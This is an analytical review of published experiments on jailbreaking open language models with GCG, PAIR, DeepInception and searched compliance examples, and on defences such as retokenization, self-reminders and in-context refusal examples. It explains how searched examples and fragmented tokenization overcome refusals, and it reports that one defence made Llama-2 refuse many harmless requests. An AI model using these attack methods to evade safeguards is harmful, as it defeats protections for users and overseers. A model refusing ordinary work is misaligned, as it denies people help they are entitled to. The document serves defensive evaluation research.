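Xu and colleagues used six attacks. They ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on 50 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench to produce attack prompts for each model. The other three attacks used largely ready-made prompts: a published set called SAP30, the DeepInception template, and 77 jailbreak templates from the internet. They combined each of the 77 templates with two requests. The success rate is the share of prompts whose answer contains no refusal phrase, and they also report the GPT-4 harm rating.

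GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR are best read as fixed attacks, with prompts optimised while the defences were inactive. The appendix doesn't state this outright, but it describes the optimised prompts as specific to each model and mentions no version specific to a defence. The results also suggest it. PAIR's success rate and average harm rating were identical with and without a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a small language model assigns low probability, on both Vicuna (88% and 4.66) and Llama-2 (18% and 1.18). Reusing one set of prompts with greedy decoding would produce identical figures, whereas a fresh run of PAIR would probably have produced at least slightly different ones.

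### The demonstration search of Zheng and colleagues

Example exchanges, which ICD uses to encourage refusals, can also encourage compliance. In the second experiment, Zheng and colleagues added two, four or eight examples of a model complying with harmful requests to the prompt. They drew the examples from a pool produced by a model with weaker safety training and excluded any example for the request being tested.

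They chose the examples either at random or with a demonstration search, which tries different examples from the pool and keeps a change if it makes a compliant opening more likely. Each search had 128 rounds of eight candidates, or at most 1,024 evaluations. With eight examples, a successful attack on undefended Llama-2 took 88 queries on average. Zheng and colleagues cite 256,000 queries for GCG, with a success rate of 54%.

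In both conditions, the examples also used a format tailored to the target model. Without that format, attacks with eight examples never succeeded against undefended Llama-2, whether the examples were random or searched. The comparison between the two conditions isolates what the search adds when the format is already tailored.

Zheng and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same 50 AdvBench requests that Xu and colleagues used for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. They ran the attack three times per request, each time from different random starting examples, and cut answers off after 100 tokens. They tested the attack against retokenization, self-reminder, ICD and SafeDecoding, but not self-examination. Without any of these defences, the success rates were as follows.

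| Examples in the prompt | Random, keyword judge | Random, Llama Guard | Searched, keyword judge | Searched, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 68% | 58% |
| 4 | 34% | 26% | 100% | 96% |
| 8 | 38% | 38% | 100% | 96% |

These figures appear to count a request as broken if any of the three runs succeeded. With four random examples, a single run averaged 17.3% by the keyword judge, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the table's 34% cannot come from a typical run or even the best one. With eight random examples, the single-run average was 24.7%, against 38% in the table. The repeated-attempt formula would have predicted 43% and 57% for three runs. It overstates success here too, as expected if some requests are much easier than others. Counting any success instead of averaging the runs makes little difference for the searched examples, which reached 97.3% with four examples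 and 99.3% with eight in an average run.

The random baseline also depends on the limit on the model's output length. When Zheng and colleagues raised this limit from 100 to 512 tokens, the keyword success rate for eight random examples fell from 38% to 18%, while the rate for examples chosen by search stayed at 100%.

### Were the defences active during the search?

Whether the searched examples count as an adaptive attack depends on how the search involved the defence. For SmoothLLM, the appendix describes a separate version of the search that includes the defence's random changes by scoring each candidate on several altered copies of the prompt.

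The appendix describes no such version for retokenization, self-reminder, ICD or SafeDecoding. In the general description, the search lowers the loss "on the target model", which could mean the model with or without the defence.

If the defence was active during the search for examples, the attack was adaptive and decoding-aware. Otherwise, it was a fixed attack carried over from the undefended model. A high success rate counts against the defence in either case, but a low one is harder to interpret. It could mean that the defence resisted an informed search, or only that examples chosen for the undefended model worked less well on the defended one.

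### A newer model and nine attacks

In their September 2026 survey, Mia and colleagues tested 16 defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model wrote the final answers in an agent system, while a second, smaller model handled decisions about tools. The defences included self-reminder, ICD, SafeDecoding and a self-evaluation check similar in purpose to self-examination, but not retokenization.

This experiment used the first 50 requests in AdvBench, whereas the other two used a selection that an earlier research group had made to avoid near-duplicates. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer gave meaningful help with the harmful request, and the researchers checked its verdicts by hand. This standard is stricter than checking only that an answer contains no refusal phrase.

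Mia and colleagues do not describe any of the nine attacks as adapted to a particular defence. PAIR and a related attack, TAP, revise their prompts in response to the target's answers, so they would be adaptive if they were run against the defended system, but Mia and colleagues do not make clear whether they were. Templates and ready-made prompts would be fixed attacks either way. The results are best treated as a broad test with mostly fixed attacks, and they do not show how the defences would perform against a search designed to defeat them.

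The table below compares the undefended success rates in this experiment with those of Xu and colleagues. A dash means the experiment did not include the attack.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B (Xu and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat (Xu and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Mia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 2% | 76% |
| PAIR | 88% | 18% | 22% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 10% | 42% |
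| SAP30 | 83% | 0% | – |
| Internet templates | 40% | 0% | – |
| TAP | – | – | 40% |
| Cipher | – | – | 40% |
| CodeChameleon | – | – | 62% |
| In-context attack | – | – | 2% |
| Jailbroken | – | – | 22% |

The judges differ, so the last column does not directly show whether the newer model is more or less robust than the older ones. The baselines show that SAP30 and the internet templates failed against undefended Llama-2, and that GCG failed against undefended Llama-3.1, so these tests cannot show whether a defence works. The average across the nine attacks on Llama-3.1 was 34%, but GCG and the in-context attack contribute almost nothing to it, so nearly all of any improvement from a defence must come from the other seven.

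### Two meanings of a jump in attack success

A report that attack success "jumped" against a defence can refer to two different comparisons. Write A(d, a) for the success rate of attack a under defence d. The effect of the search is

A(d, searched) − A(d, random),

which keeps the defence the same and changes how the attacker chooses the examples. The effect of the defence is

A(none, a) − A(d, a),

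which keeps the attack the same and removes the defence.

The results from Zheng and colleagues on undefended models show why the effect of the search needs to be separated from the effect of the defence. With four examples and the keyword judge, the search raised attack success from 34% to 100% on a model with no added defence. If success under some defence also rose from 34% to 100%, the 66-point increase would reflect the power of the search, and the defence would have had no measurable effect with or without the search.

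Now suppose a defence reduced the success rate of the random examples to 0% but left that of the searched examples at 100%. The jump would be 100 points, larger than before, even though this defence did more good than the previous one by stopping the fixed attack completely. A large jump can thus come from a defence that works well against the weaker attack, and the only way to tell whether it does is to look at the undefended rate for each attack.

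### What 50 requests can resolve

With 50 requests, each one is worth two percentage points. If 17 of 50 succeed, the observed rate is 34%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 48%. Suppose that the same attack succeeds on 21 requests, or 42%, with a defence in place. Treating the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 50 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 50) ≈ 0.097,

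or 9.7 points. The observed difference of 8 points is smaller than one standard error, so it gives no good reason to think that the defence made matters worse. Starting from 34%, a difference would have to reach about 19 points, or roughly ten requests, to stand out at the usual 5% level.

The experiments apply the defended and undefended conditions to the same requests, so a paired comparison could be more sensitive. Even so, the difference in this example could still be due to chance. At best, four requests changed from failure to success and none changed the other way. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

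Perfect scores are also imprecise. An attack with a true success rate of 93% would succeed on all 50 requests about 2.7% of the time, so a result of 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 93%. By the same calculation, 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Differences such as 96% against 100% therefore can't reliably show which defence is better. The gap between 34% and 100% in the demonstration search is far too large to be chance.

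These calculations treat the requests as a random sample, but they are a curated selection from AdvBench. Xu and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues all used the same selection, so agreement between their results does not show that the findings extend to other requests. Zheng and colleagues ran one check on a different collection, HarmBench, using undefended Llama-2, eight examples and the longer answer limit. By the keyword judge, random examples succeeded on 2.5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 18% of AdvBench requests under the same limit. Searched examples succeeded on 92.5% of HarmBench requests.

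## Retokenization, or splitting the input differently

Retokenization splits the user's message into different tokens without changing its text. The version researchers have tested uses a randomised form of byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most common method of building a tokenizer.

### Byte-pair encoding and BPE-dropout

BPE starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It counts the adjacent pairs of tokens in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. It records the merges in order. To tokenize a word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and repeatedly applies the earliest recorded merge that applies, until none does. The same word therefore always gives the same tokens.

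Take the word "breaking", and suppose the table contains these merges in this order:

i+n, in+g, b+r, e+a, ea+k, br+eak, break+ing.

The tokenizer first builds "ing", then "br", "ea" and "eak". It joins "br" and "eak" into "break", then joins "break" and "ing" into the single token "breaking".

*BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) added randomness to this procedure. At each step, the tokenizer drops each available merge with probability p and applies the first one that remains. A dropped merge becomes available again at the next step, so dropping it often only delays it. The tokenizer stops when it drops every available merge in one step. For example, once it has merged the letters of "breaking" into "break" and "ing", only one merge is left. With p = 0.2, the tokenizer drops that merge one time in five, and the model receives two tokens instead of one.

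Dropping 20% of merges breaks tokens that take many merges to build more often than short ones, and it can't break a single character. In the example, each of the last four merges is normally the only one available when it comes up, so the word stays whole only about 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time, not 80%.

Provilkov and colleagues designed BPE-dropout to train translation models. Seeing the same word in several segmentations helped the models learn how words are built. They usually set p to 0.1, which made sentences about 1.25 times as long in tokens, and they turned dropout off after training. Models trained with a high p could not translate, because the standard segmentation they received in use was too unlike their training text. Retokenization as a defence creates the opposite mismatch, because the model was trained on standard segmentation and receives a random one in use.

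### The assumption about suffixes

Jain and colleagues wanted a milder defence than paraphrasing, which can change what the user asked, or filtering, which leaves the user with no answer when it blocks a suspicious prompt. They hypothesised that optimised attacks exploit particular combinations of tokens, and that splitting the input into smaller tokens might disrupt them. Ordinary language should suffer less, because models have already seen broken words in the misspellings and odd fragments in their training data.

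A simple calculation shows why retokenization is appealing. Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens, each independently survives with probability 0.8, and the attack fails if any of them breaks. The whole suffix then survives with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. An ordinary question doesn't need every token intact, since a reader who knows the pieces "break" and "ing" can still work out "breaking".

The figure of 0.8 per token simplifies how BPE-dropout works, as the example of "breaking" shows. The calculation also assumes that one broken token ruins the suffix, which the original experiment gives good reason to doubt.

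### The original experiment

Jain and colleagues tested dropout rates of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on three open models and averaged four runs because the segmentation is random. They had optimised the suffix on two, Vicuna and Guanaco, and included the third, Falcon, because it has a different vocabulary. A rate of 0.4 worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco. The table shows the attack success rates with no dropout and at 0.4, including those for an adaptive suffix.

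| Model | Dropout rate | Plain request | Original suffix | Adaptive suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0 | 6% | 79% | 7% |
| Vicuna | 0.4 | 11% | 52% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 0 | 31% | 95% | 77% |
| Guanaco | 0.4 | 33% | 52% | 50% |
| Falcon | 0 | 78% | 70% | 87% |
| Falcon | 0.4 | 73% | 78% | 81% |

At a dropout rate of 0.4, the same simple calculation gives the suffix a 0.6²⁰ chance of keeping all 20 tokens intact, or about one in 27,000. If it needed all of them, the attack should have succeeded about as often as a plain request. But on Vicuna the suffix still raised the success rate by 41 percentage points over plain requests, compared with 73 without dropout. On Guanaco the increase fell from 64 points to 19. The defence weakened the suffix, but the suffix could evidently still work with many of its tokens split.

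Falcon answered most plain harmful requests, so its results are weak evidence about the defence. Without dropout, the suffix did no better than a plain request. Dropout raised the suffix's success rate from 70% to 78%.

The adaptive suffix consisted only of units that dropout could not split further. Under dropout, it did no better than the original suffix on Vicuna or Guanaco. But Jain and colleagues note that they optimised it with dropout switched off. They used their knowledge of the defence to choose the form of the suffix, but the search received no feedback from the defence. On Vicuna, the adaptive suffix was also ineffective without the defence, succeeding 7% of the time compared with 6% for plain requests. Its 11% success rate under dropout therefore reflects the weakness of the suffix more than the strength of retokenization.

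A more demanding test would have scored each candidate suffix over several random segmentations, as Athalye and colleagues averaged over random choices when they attacked image defences. This would have multiplied the computation needed for a search that was already slow. Jain and colleagues acknowledged that their adaptive attacks were difficult partly because the text optimisers then available were weak, and that better ones might change the result.

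Randomness also gives an attacker another chance to succeed with the same prompt, because BPE-dropout can split it differently on each submission, even with greedy decoding. An average over four runs estimates the success rate of one attempt, which may be much lower than the rate for an attacker who keeps trying. A developer could avoid this by always splitting a given text the same way, but the attacker could then search for a prompt that works against that fixed method.

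### The cost to ordinary users

Retokenization at a dropout rate of 0.4 lowered two models' scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that measures how often judges prefer a model's answers to those of a reference model. Vicuna's score fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, and Guanaco's fell from 53.2% to 48.9%. Jain and colleagues describe the models' performance as degraded but not destroyed. The extra tokens also take up more of the limited text the model can process.

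Stronger dropout can make the request hard to understand. In one example with a dropout rate of 0.8, Vicuna replied to a harmful request by asking what the user meant. That reply stops the attack, but a user with a legitimate question might get it too.

### Results against other attacks

Xu and colleagues tested retokenization with a dropout rate of 0.2, which became a common setting. They credit this setting to Jain and colleagues, although the original experiment found 0.4 more effective against suffixes. BPE-dropout is still the usual way to implement the defence, and *LightDefense* (2025) uses it as a baseline.

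The table shows the share of answers without a refusal phrase, followed in brackets by GPT-4's average harm rating on a scale of 1 to 5. The first two rows are plain harmful requests from two collections. The other six are the fixed attacks in the main comparison.

| Input | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, retokenized | Llama-2, no defence | Llama-2, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, AdvBench | 8% (1.34) | 30% (1.58) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (1.00) |
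| Plain, HEx-PHI | 17% (1.58) | 33% (1.74) | 2% (1.01) | 15% (1.04) |
| GCG | 100% (4.70) | 42% (1.58) | 32% (2.48) | 2% (1.00) |
| AutoDAN | 88% (4.92) | 76% (2.62) | 2% (1.08) | 10% (1.14) |
| PAIR | 88% (4.66) | 76% (3.76) | 18% (1.18) | 20% (1.16) |
| DeepInception | 100% (3.62) | 100% (3.16) | 10% (1.18) | 40% (1.16) |
| SAP30 | 83% (4.18) | 72% (3.80) | 0% (1.00) | 5% (1.01) |
| Internet templates | 40% (3.63) | 53% (2.58) | 0% (1.06) | 3% (1.03) |

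Retokenization worked best against GCG, the attack it was meant to stop. On Vicuna, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 42%. The improvement seems even larger than that, because retokenized GCG prompts received an average harm rating of 1.58, the same as retokenized plain requests. On Llama-2, the success rate fell from 32% to 2%.

The defence did much less against attacks written in readable language. DeepInception's fictional framing still got an answer without a refusal phrase every time on Vicuna, and PAIR's success rate fell by only 12 points. Both attacks depend on the meaning of the text, which doesn't change when the tokenizer splits some words differently.

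Retokenization even made some requests more likely to get past the model. The success rate of plain AdvBench requests against Vicuna rose from 8% to 30%. Even if the test used only 50 requests, this increase would be about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Jain and colleagues had found a smaller rise, from 6% to 11%, despite using a higher dropout rate. Their setup differed in several ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but they also concluded that models that refuse properly tokenized requests are worse at refusing when the tokenization is disrupted.

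These increases partly reflect the keyword judge. The 30% of Vicuna's answers that counted as successes had an average harm rating of at most 2.9, since every other answer received at least 1. The gap between the two measures is larger for DeepInception on Llama-2, where the success rate rose from 10% to 40% but the average harm rating fell from 1.18 to 1.16. The 40% of answers that counted as successes averaged at most 1.4. Llama-2 gave fewer recognisable refusals, but GPT-4 rated the answers it gave instead as almost harmless.

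On Vicuna, by contrast, the harm ratings make the defence look better than the success rates do. Averaged over the six attacks, the success rate fell only from 83% to 70%, while the rating fell from 4.3 to 2.9. AutoDAN's rating dropped by more than two points, although its success rate dropped by only 12 percentage points. Perhaps Vicuna often misread the broken prompts and gave vague or irrelevant answers. That would prevent some harm, but through the same misreading that lowers the quality of answers to ordinary users.

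### Results against searched examples

Zheng and colleagues provide the clearest comparison with a search that uses output probabilities. They tested their random and searched examples on Llama-2 with a 20% dropout rate. Each cell gives the success rate according to the keyword judge, with Llama Guard's figure in brackets.

| Examples | Random, no defence | Random, retokenized | Searched, no defence | Searched, retokenized |
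|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% (0%) | 2% (2%) | 68% (58%) | 72% (64%) |
| 4 | 34% (26%) | 48% (36%) | 100% (96%) | 98% (94%) |
| 8 | 38% (38%) | 76% (70%) | 100% (96%) | 100% (96%) |

When Zheng and colleagues searched for the examples to use, the keyword success rate under retokenization rose from 2% to 72% with two examples, from 48% to 98% with four, and from 76% to 100% with eight. The search accounts for these increases, since it raised success by similar or larger amounts on the undefended model, apart from a two-point difference with two examples. After the search, any difference retokenization made was small enough for chance to explain.

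The defence seems to have helped the attack when the examples were random. The rise from 34% to 48% with four examples could be chance, but the rise from 38% to 76% with eight is about four standard errors. The increase was nearly as large when Llama Guard judged the responses, so the keyword list can't fully explain it.

Counting any success in three runs is also unlikely to explain the whole increase. Even if random segmentation made the runs independent, three runs at the undefended model's single-run success rate would produce at least one success only about 57% of the time, well below 76%. Individual runs therefore probably succeeded more often too.

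If the retokenizer was inactive during the search, the result is arguably more damaging, because examples chosen for the undefended model would have kept working even when the tokenizer split them at random. Zheng and colleagues interpret the result as showing that retokenization changes how the model encodes the prompt, but not enough to stop this attack.

### What survives a different segmentation

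Unlike a GCG suffix, the demonstrations and the fictional framing work through the meaning of the text. If the model can still follow a retokenized question, it can usually also follow a retokenized story or set of examples.

In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) measured how much meaning survives retokenization. They wrote 15 harmless multiple-choice questions and gave them to three small models, sampling 128 segmentations of each question at each distance from the standard one. Accuracy declined smoothly as the distance grew. The question set was tiny, but larger benchmarks support the general result.

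*Broken Tokens?* (2025) tests three newer models on standard benchmarks, with the input split at random or into single characters. The table gives results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, and the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Model | MMLU, standard | MMLU, random | MMLU, characters | ARC-Easy, standard | ARC-Easy, random | ARC-Easy, characters |
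|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71.7% | 68.0% | 64.4% | 94.4% | 92.2% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% | 91.3% | 78.7% | 69.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.5% | 43.2% | 30.4% | 85.4% | 48.4% | 36.4% |

Qwen's performance fell little even when its input was split into single characters, while OLMo's fell a great deal. Retokenization would therefore do little harm to ordinary users of a model like Qwen, but it would also leave the meaning of a jailbreak intact. On a model like OLMo, it might obscure more jailbreaks, but also more legitimate questions. These tests split the input differently from BPE-dropout at 20%, so their figures don't estimate how much the defence would harm ordinary use.

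### Why refusals weaken

Geh and colleagues found that safety-trained models refuse harmful requests less reliably when the requests are split into unusual tokens, even when the models still understand them. Li, Wu and Liu (2026) found the same in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*.

The likely reason is that a model's original training text contains plenty of typing errors and fragments, while safety training uses a much smaller set of mostly clean requests. Geh and colleagues argue that safety training shifts probability from harmful answers to refusals around the standard segmentation, which leaves other segmentations less well covered.

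Li and colleagues looked for this gap by scanning 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets, and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. In a test, their scanner caught nearly all heavily altered prompts but missed many with only a few inserted breaks. Developers rarely publish their own safety data, so these datasets can only suggest what the models were trained on.

The same researchers also considered whether rare tokens might weaken every response, including refusals, regardless of safety training. They compared base and safety-trained versions of three models by subtracting the highest score for an agreeing first word from the highest score for a refusing one. On harmful requests in standard form, the average difference was between 1.6 and 2.6 for the base models and between 9.0 and 15.7 for the trained ones. Most of the tendency to refuse therefore came from safety training,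 so gaps in that training are a plausible cause of the weakness, though the rare tokens themselves may also contribute.

Retokenization could break an optimised suffix and still let more plain harmful requests through, because it cannot change the suffix alone. It splits the whole message differently, which moves the request away from the form in which the model learned to refuse.

### Training models to refuse broken requests

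Jain and colleagues suggested applying BPE-dropout during fine-tuning so that the model also learns to refuse retokenized requests. This had some precedent, since the translation models that Provilkov and colleagues trained with BPE-dropout translated noisy text better.

Li and colleagues tested a related idea in 2026 by rewriting half of the harmful training prompts with altered spelling, spacing or capitals and pairing them with refusals. Supervised fine-tuning largely stopped the corresponding attacks on three of five model families, but it also raised those models' refusal rates on harmless requests by 19 to 61 percentage points. Direct preference optimization did not protect models consistently when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds and sets of prompts.

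All of these runs trained only a small set of added weights, and most used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so a developer who included such prompts throughout safety training might do better. The experiment also altered the text of the prompts, which BPE-dropout leaves unchanged. Still, it suggests that adding fragmented examples to the training data is not enough. The model also has to learn which fragmented requests are harmful.

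## Self-reminder and in-context refusal examples

Self-reminder and ICD leave the user's message unchanged and add text around it. Self-reminder tells the model to answer responsibly. ICD shows the model a harmful request followed by a refusal and relies on in-context learning to make it refuse the next harmful request. Both work only if the model gives the developer's text more weight than the attacker's, although it receives both as one sequence of tokens.

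### What the developer adds

Xu et al. and Zheng et al. used the same wording for self-reminder. They added two sentences after the original system prompt, instructing the model to be a responsible AI that does not generate harmful or misleading content and to answer the coming query responsibly. They repeated the rule in a final sentence after the user's message, so the model processes it again just before generating its first words, where a refusal usually begins.

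ICD places its text earlier. In the version Zheng and colleagues tested, each refused request appears as a previous exchange in the conversation, so the model reads the refusals before the attacker's message. Xu and colleagues used a single refusal, which they took from another paper to avoid overlap with their test requests. Zheng and colleagues tried one, two and four refusals. The request in their printed refusal example is worded much like those in the attacker's examples, which should have made it easy for the model to treat the refusal as relevant.

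### The original studies

Xie and colleagues took the idea of self-reminder from psychology, where it refers to the ways people prompt themselves to stick to an intention. They gave ChatGPT harmful instructions combined with jailbreak prompts, and adding the reminder cut the attack success rate from 67.21% to 19.34%. Because the jailbreaks were a fixed collection, the result shows only that the reminder stopped most of the prompts people were already sharing. An attacker who noticed which attempts still worked could keep using them.

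Wei and colleagues proposed ICD together with its mirror image, an in-context attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. They explain both by treating the model's behaviour as a mixture of a harmful and a safe distribution of answers, with the examples in the prompt shifting the balance between them. A simplified version of the idea uses Bayes' rule. If the prompt contains examples e₁ to eₙ, then

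odds(harmful | e₁, …, eₙ) = odds(harmful) × Πᵢ [P(eᵢ | harmful) / P(eᵢ | safe)],

where the odds compare the harmful distribution with the safe one, and each ratio measures how much better an example fits the harmful distribution. The ratios multiply, so a few examples can have a large effect.

Suppose the odds of the harmful distribution against the safe one start at 1 to 1,000, and each example of compliance is ten times as likely under the harmful distribution. Two examples bring the odds to 1 to 10, four bring them to 10 to 1, and eight bring them to 100,000 to 1. If a refusal is ten times as likely under the safe distribution, it cancels one example of compliance. Four refusals would more than cancel two examples of compliance, but against eight they would leave the odds at 10 to 1 in the attacker's favour.

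A language model doesn't literally carry out this calculation, and the examples in a prompt are not independent. But the formula implies that refusals should help most when the attacker supplies few examples, and later experiments can test this.

Neither the self-reminder study nor the original tests of ICD used an attack tailored to the defence. Mia and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that ICD's key limitation is that adaptive attacks can reduce its robustness.

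### Fixed attacks on Vicuna and Llama-2

Xu and colleagues tested both defences against the same six fixed attacks they used against retokenization. The table gives the share of Vicuna's answers that contained no refusal phrase, with GPT-4's average harm rating from 1 to 5 in brackets.

| Input | No defence | Self-reminder | ICD, one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, AdvBench | 8% (1.34) | 0% (1.06) | 0% (1.00) |
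| Plain, HEx-PHI | 17% (1.58) | 8% (1.23) | 6% (1.20) |
| GCG | 100% (4.70) | 42% (2.76) | 70% (3.86) |
| AutoDAN | 88% (4.92) | 70% (4.64) | 80% (4.50) |
| PAIR | 88% (4.66) | 48% (2.72) | 54% (3.22) |
| DeepInception | 100% (3.62) | 100% (3.66) | 100% (3.96) |
| SAP30 | 83% (4.18) | 45% (2.75) | 47% (2.80) |
| Internet templates | 40% (3.63) | 35% (3.55) | 38% (3.56) |

The average success rate across the six attacks fell from 83% to 57% with self-reminder and to 65% with ICD. Both defences also made Vicuna refuse plain harmful requests more often, whereas retokenization had made it refuse them less often.

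Neither defence helped against DeepInception, the fictional-framing attack. The success rate stayed at 100%, and the harm ratings did not fall either, so the lack of improvement is not an artefact of the keyword judge. A rule against harmful content only helps if the model recognises its own answer as harmful, and Vicuna apparently did not when the answer was part of a story. ICD's single example showed a refusal of a bluntly worded request, so the model had little reason to connect it with a piece of fiction.

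The reminder also did almost nothing against the internet templates, where the reduction from 40% to 35% is within the range of chance for 154 prompts. Xie and colleagues had tested similar prompts on ChatGPT and found a drop of nearly 48 percentage points. One plausible reason for the difference is that a reminder adds no ability to recognise harm, so its effect depends on how much safety training the model already has. ChatGPT had far more of this training than Vicuna.

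Self-reminder may have worked against GCG partly because it inserts a sentence between the adversarial suffix and the model's answer. GCG optimises the suffix for the exact position directly before the answer, so almost any sentence inserted there might have weakened it. ICD changes only the text before the user's message, and GCG kept a success rate of 70% against it. A test with a neutral sentence in place of the reminder would separate the effect of the insertion from the effect of the wording. The wording must contribute something, because the reminder also reduced the success of plain requests and of PAIR prompts written in ordinary language.

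The defences had an easier task on Llama-2, where none of the six attacks succeeded more than 32% of the time without them. With ICD, no attack succeeded. Self-reminder also stopped GCG, AutoDAN, SAP30 and the templates completely, but PAIR still succeeded 14% of the time and DeepInception 4%. Their average harm ratings were only 1.14 and 1.00 out of 5, so PAIR's seven supposed successes averaged at most 2, and GPT-4 rated both of DeepInception's as harmless.

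### What one refusal cost Llama-2

ICD had a perfect record on Llama-2, but it made the model much less useful. Xu and colleagues measured this with MT-Bench, which scores from 1 to 10 how well a model follows instructions in eight areas, including writing, mathematics and coding. They also used 800 instructions from Just-Eval, which scores answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The table shows the MT-Bench score, the Just-Eval helpfulness score and the Just-Eval average.

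| Model | Defence | MT-Bench | Helpfulness | Just-Eval average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | None | 6.70 | 4.25 | 4.34 |
| Vicuna | ICD | 6.81 | 4.25 | 4.39 |
| Llama-2 | None | 6.38 | 4.15 | 4.45 |
| Llama-2 | ICD | 3.96 | 3.52 | 3.95 |

Llama-2's MT-Bench score fell by 38%, while Vicuna's rose slightly. Xu and colleagues suggest that defences that lower Llama-2's score may be over-sensitive. This fits the idea of competing distributions. Llama-2 already tended to refuse, so one example of a refusal could make it refuse harmless requests too, while Vicuna was less prone to refuse to begin with.

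The scores don't measure how many harmless requests Llama-2 refused. If refusals caused the whole drop on MT-Bench, at least 45% of its answers would have to be refusals, because it would take that many answers at the minimum score of 1 to lower the average to 3.96. The same calculation for Just-Eval's helpfulness score gives at least 20%. The true shares could be lower if the other answers also got worse.

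A model that refuses many harmless requests will refuse many jailbreaks too, so the 0% success rates on Llama-2 are not evidence that one example refusal taught it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. ICD had no measurable downside on Vicuna, but it also stopped far fewer attacks there.

Xu and colleagues didn't report helpfulness scores for self-reminder. The later experiment by Mia and colleagues, on newer models, fills some of this gap.

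### Searched examples against a reminder

Zheng and colleagues used examples of compliance to attack both defences on Llama-2. The attack never succeeded with two random examples, with or without a defence. The other success rates are below, as measured by the keyword judge, with Llama Guard's figure in brackets.

| Added defence | 4 random | 8 random | 2 searched | 4 searched | 8 searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
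| None | 34% (26%) | 38% (38%) | 68% (58%) | 100% (96%) | 100% (96%) |
| Self-reminder | 42% (36%) | 48% (44%) | 80% (74%) | 100% (96%) | 100% (94%) |
| ICD, 1 refusal | 8% (6%) | 34% (34%) | 46% (38%) | 98% (94%) | 100% (96%) |
| ICD, 2 refusals | 4% (4%) | 32% (30%) | 22% (20%) | 98% (94%) | 100% (94%) |
| ICD, 4 refusals | 6% (6%) | 34% (34%) | 16% (16%) | 94% (86%) | 100% (96%) |

Under self-reminder, searching for the four examples raised the attack's success rate from 42% to 100%. Most of this increase would have happened without the reminder, because the search also raised the rate from 34% to 100% on the undefended model. The stronger evidence against self-reminder is that the attack succeeded more often with the reminder than without it in every column where the defence had room to help.

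The largest of these increases as measured by the keyword judge, from 68% to 80%, is six requests out of 50 and could be chance. The increases don't independently confirm one another, because they all come from the same 50 requests. The safest conclusion is that self-reminder gave no measurable protection against this attack, whether or not the attacker searched for the examples.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the reminder may have weakened Llama-2's safety training by modifying its default system message. Their version kept the original text and added to it, but Llama-2 may refuse most reliably when given the default message alone, much as models refuse most reliably when their input has its standard tokenization.

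The results on fixed attacks cast doubt on this as a general explanation. When Xu and colleagues used the same reminder on the same model, the success rate of GCG fell from 32% to 0% and that of DeepInception from 10% to 4%. If changing the system message weakens Llama-2's safety, the reminder's benefit must outweigh that effect against these attacks. Neither paper tested a harmless change to the system message, which would show whether the change itself weakens safety.

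Another, simpler reason the reminder adds so little is that Llama-2's default message already includes an instruction to give safe answers, so self-reminder is in effect a second reminder.

Zheng and colleagues provide evidence of this first reminder's effect by comparing attacks with and without the default message. PAP, an attack that rewrites requests using human persuasion techniques, succeeded on 78% of requests without the message and 26% with it. Measured with Llama Guard, the rates were 56% and 12%. AutoDAN's success rate was 60.8% without the message and 2% with it, although the two figures come from different papers. The demonstration search with eight examples succeeded on 100% of requests with or without the message.

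A safety instruction in the prompt can therefore greatly reduce the success of prompts that an attacker has already written, but it had no visible effect once the attacker could search for examples that raised the probability of a compliant opening. Zheng and colleagues included the correct system message in their attacks on Llama-2, so the search had to succeed with that instruction in place.

### Refusals and compliance in the same prompt

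ICD did better than self-reminder against the same attack, and it still partly worked when the attacker used search. With two searched examples in the attack, the success rate was 68% without a defence, 46% with one refusal example, 22% with two and 16% with four. Four refusal examples therefore cut the number of successful requests from 34 to 8 out of 50. This difference is much too large to be due to chance, and Llama Guard's figures show the same pattern.

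Most of the benefit came from the first two refusal examples. Going from two to four stopped the attack on only three more requests, which could be chance. Adding examples may help only up to a point, or the remaining requests may have been the easiest to break.

When the attacker used four examples, the defence worked only if they were chosen at random. In that case, one refusal example cut the attack's success rate from 34% to 8%. When the attacker selected them by search instead, the attack succeeded on 98% of requests against one or two refusal examples and on 94% against four. With eight examples selected by search, it succeeded on every request, regardless of the number of refusal examples.

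The developer's refusals and the attacker's examples of compliance work the same way, as evidence in the prompt about how the model should continue, and the attacker can add more of it. The earlier calculation assumed that one refusal cancels one example of compliance, but in the results an example chosen by search carried more weight than a refusal. The attack succeeded on 22% of requests with two examples on each side and 94% with four on each side. If the examples had cancelled each other, neither attack should have worked much better than the request on its own.

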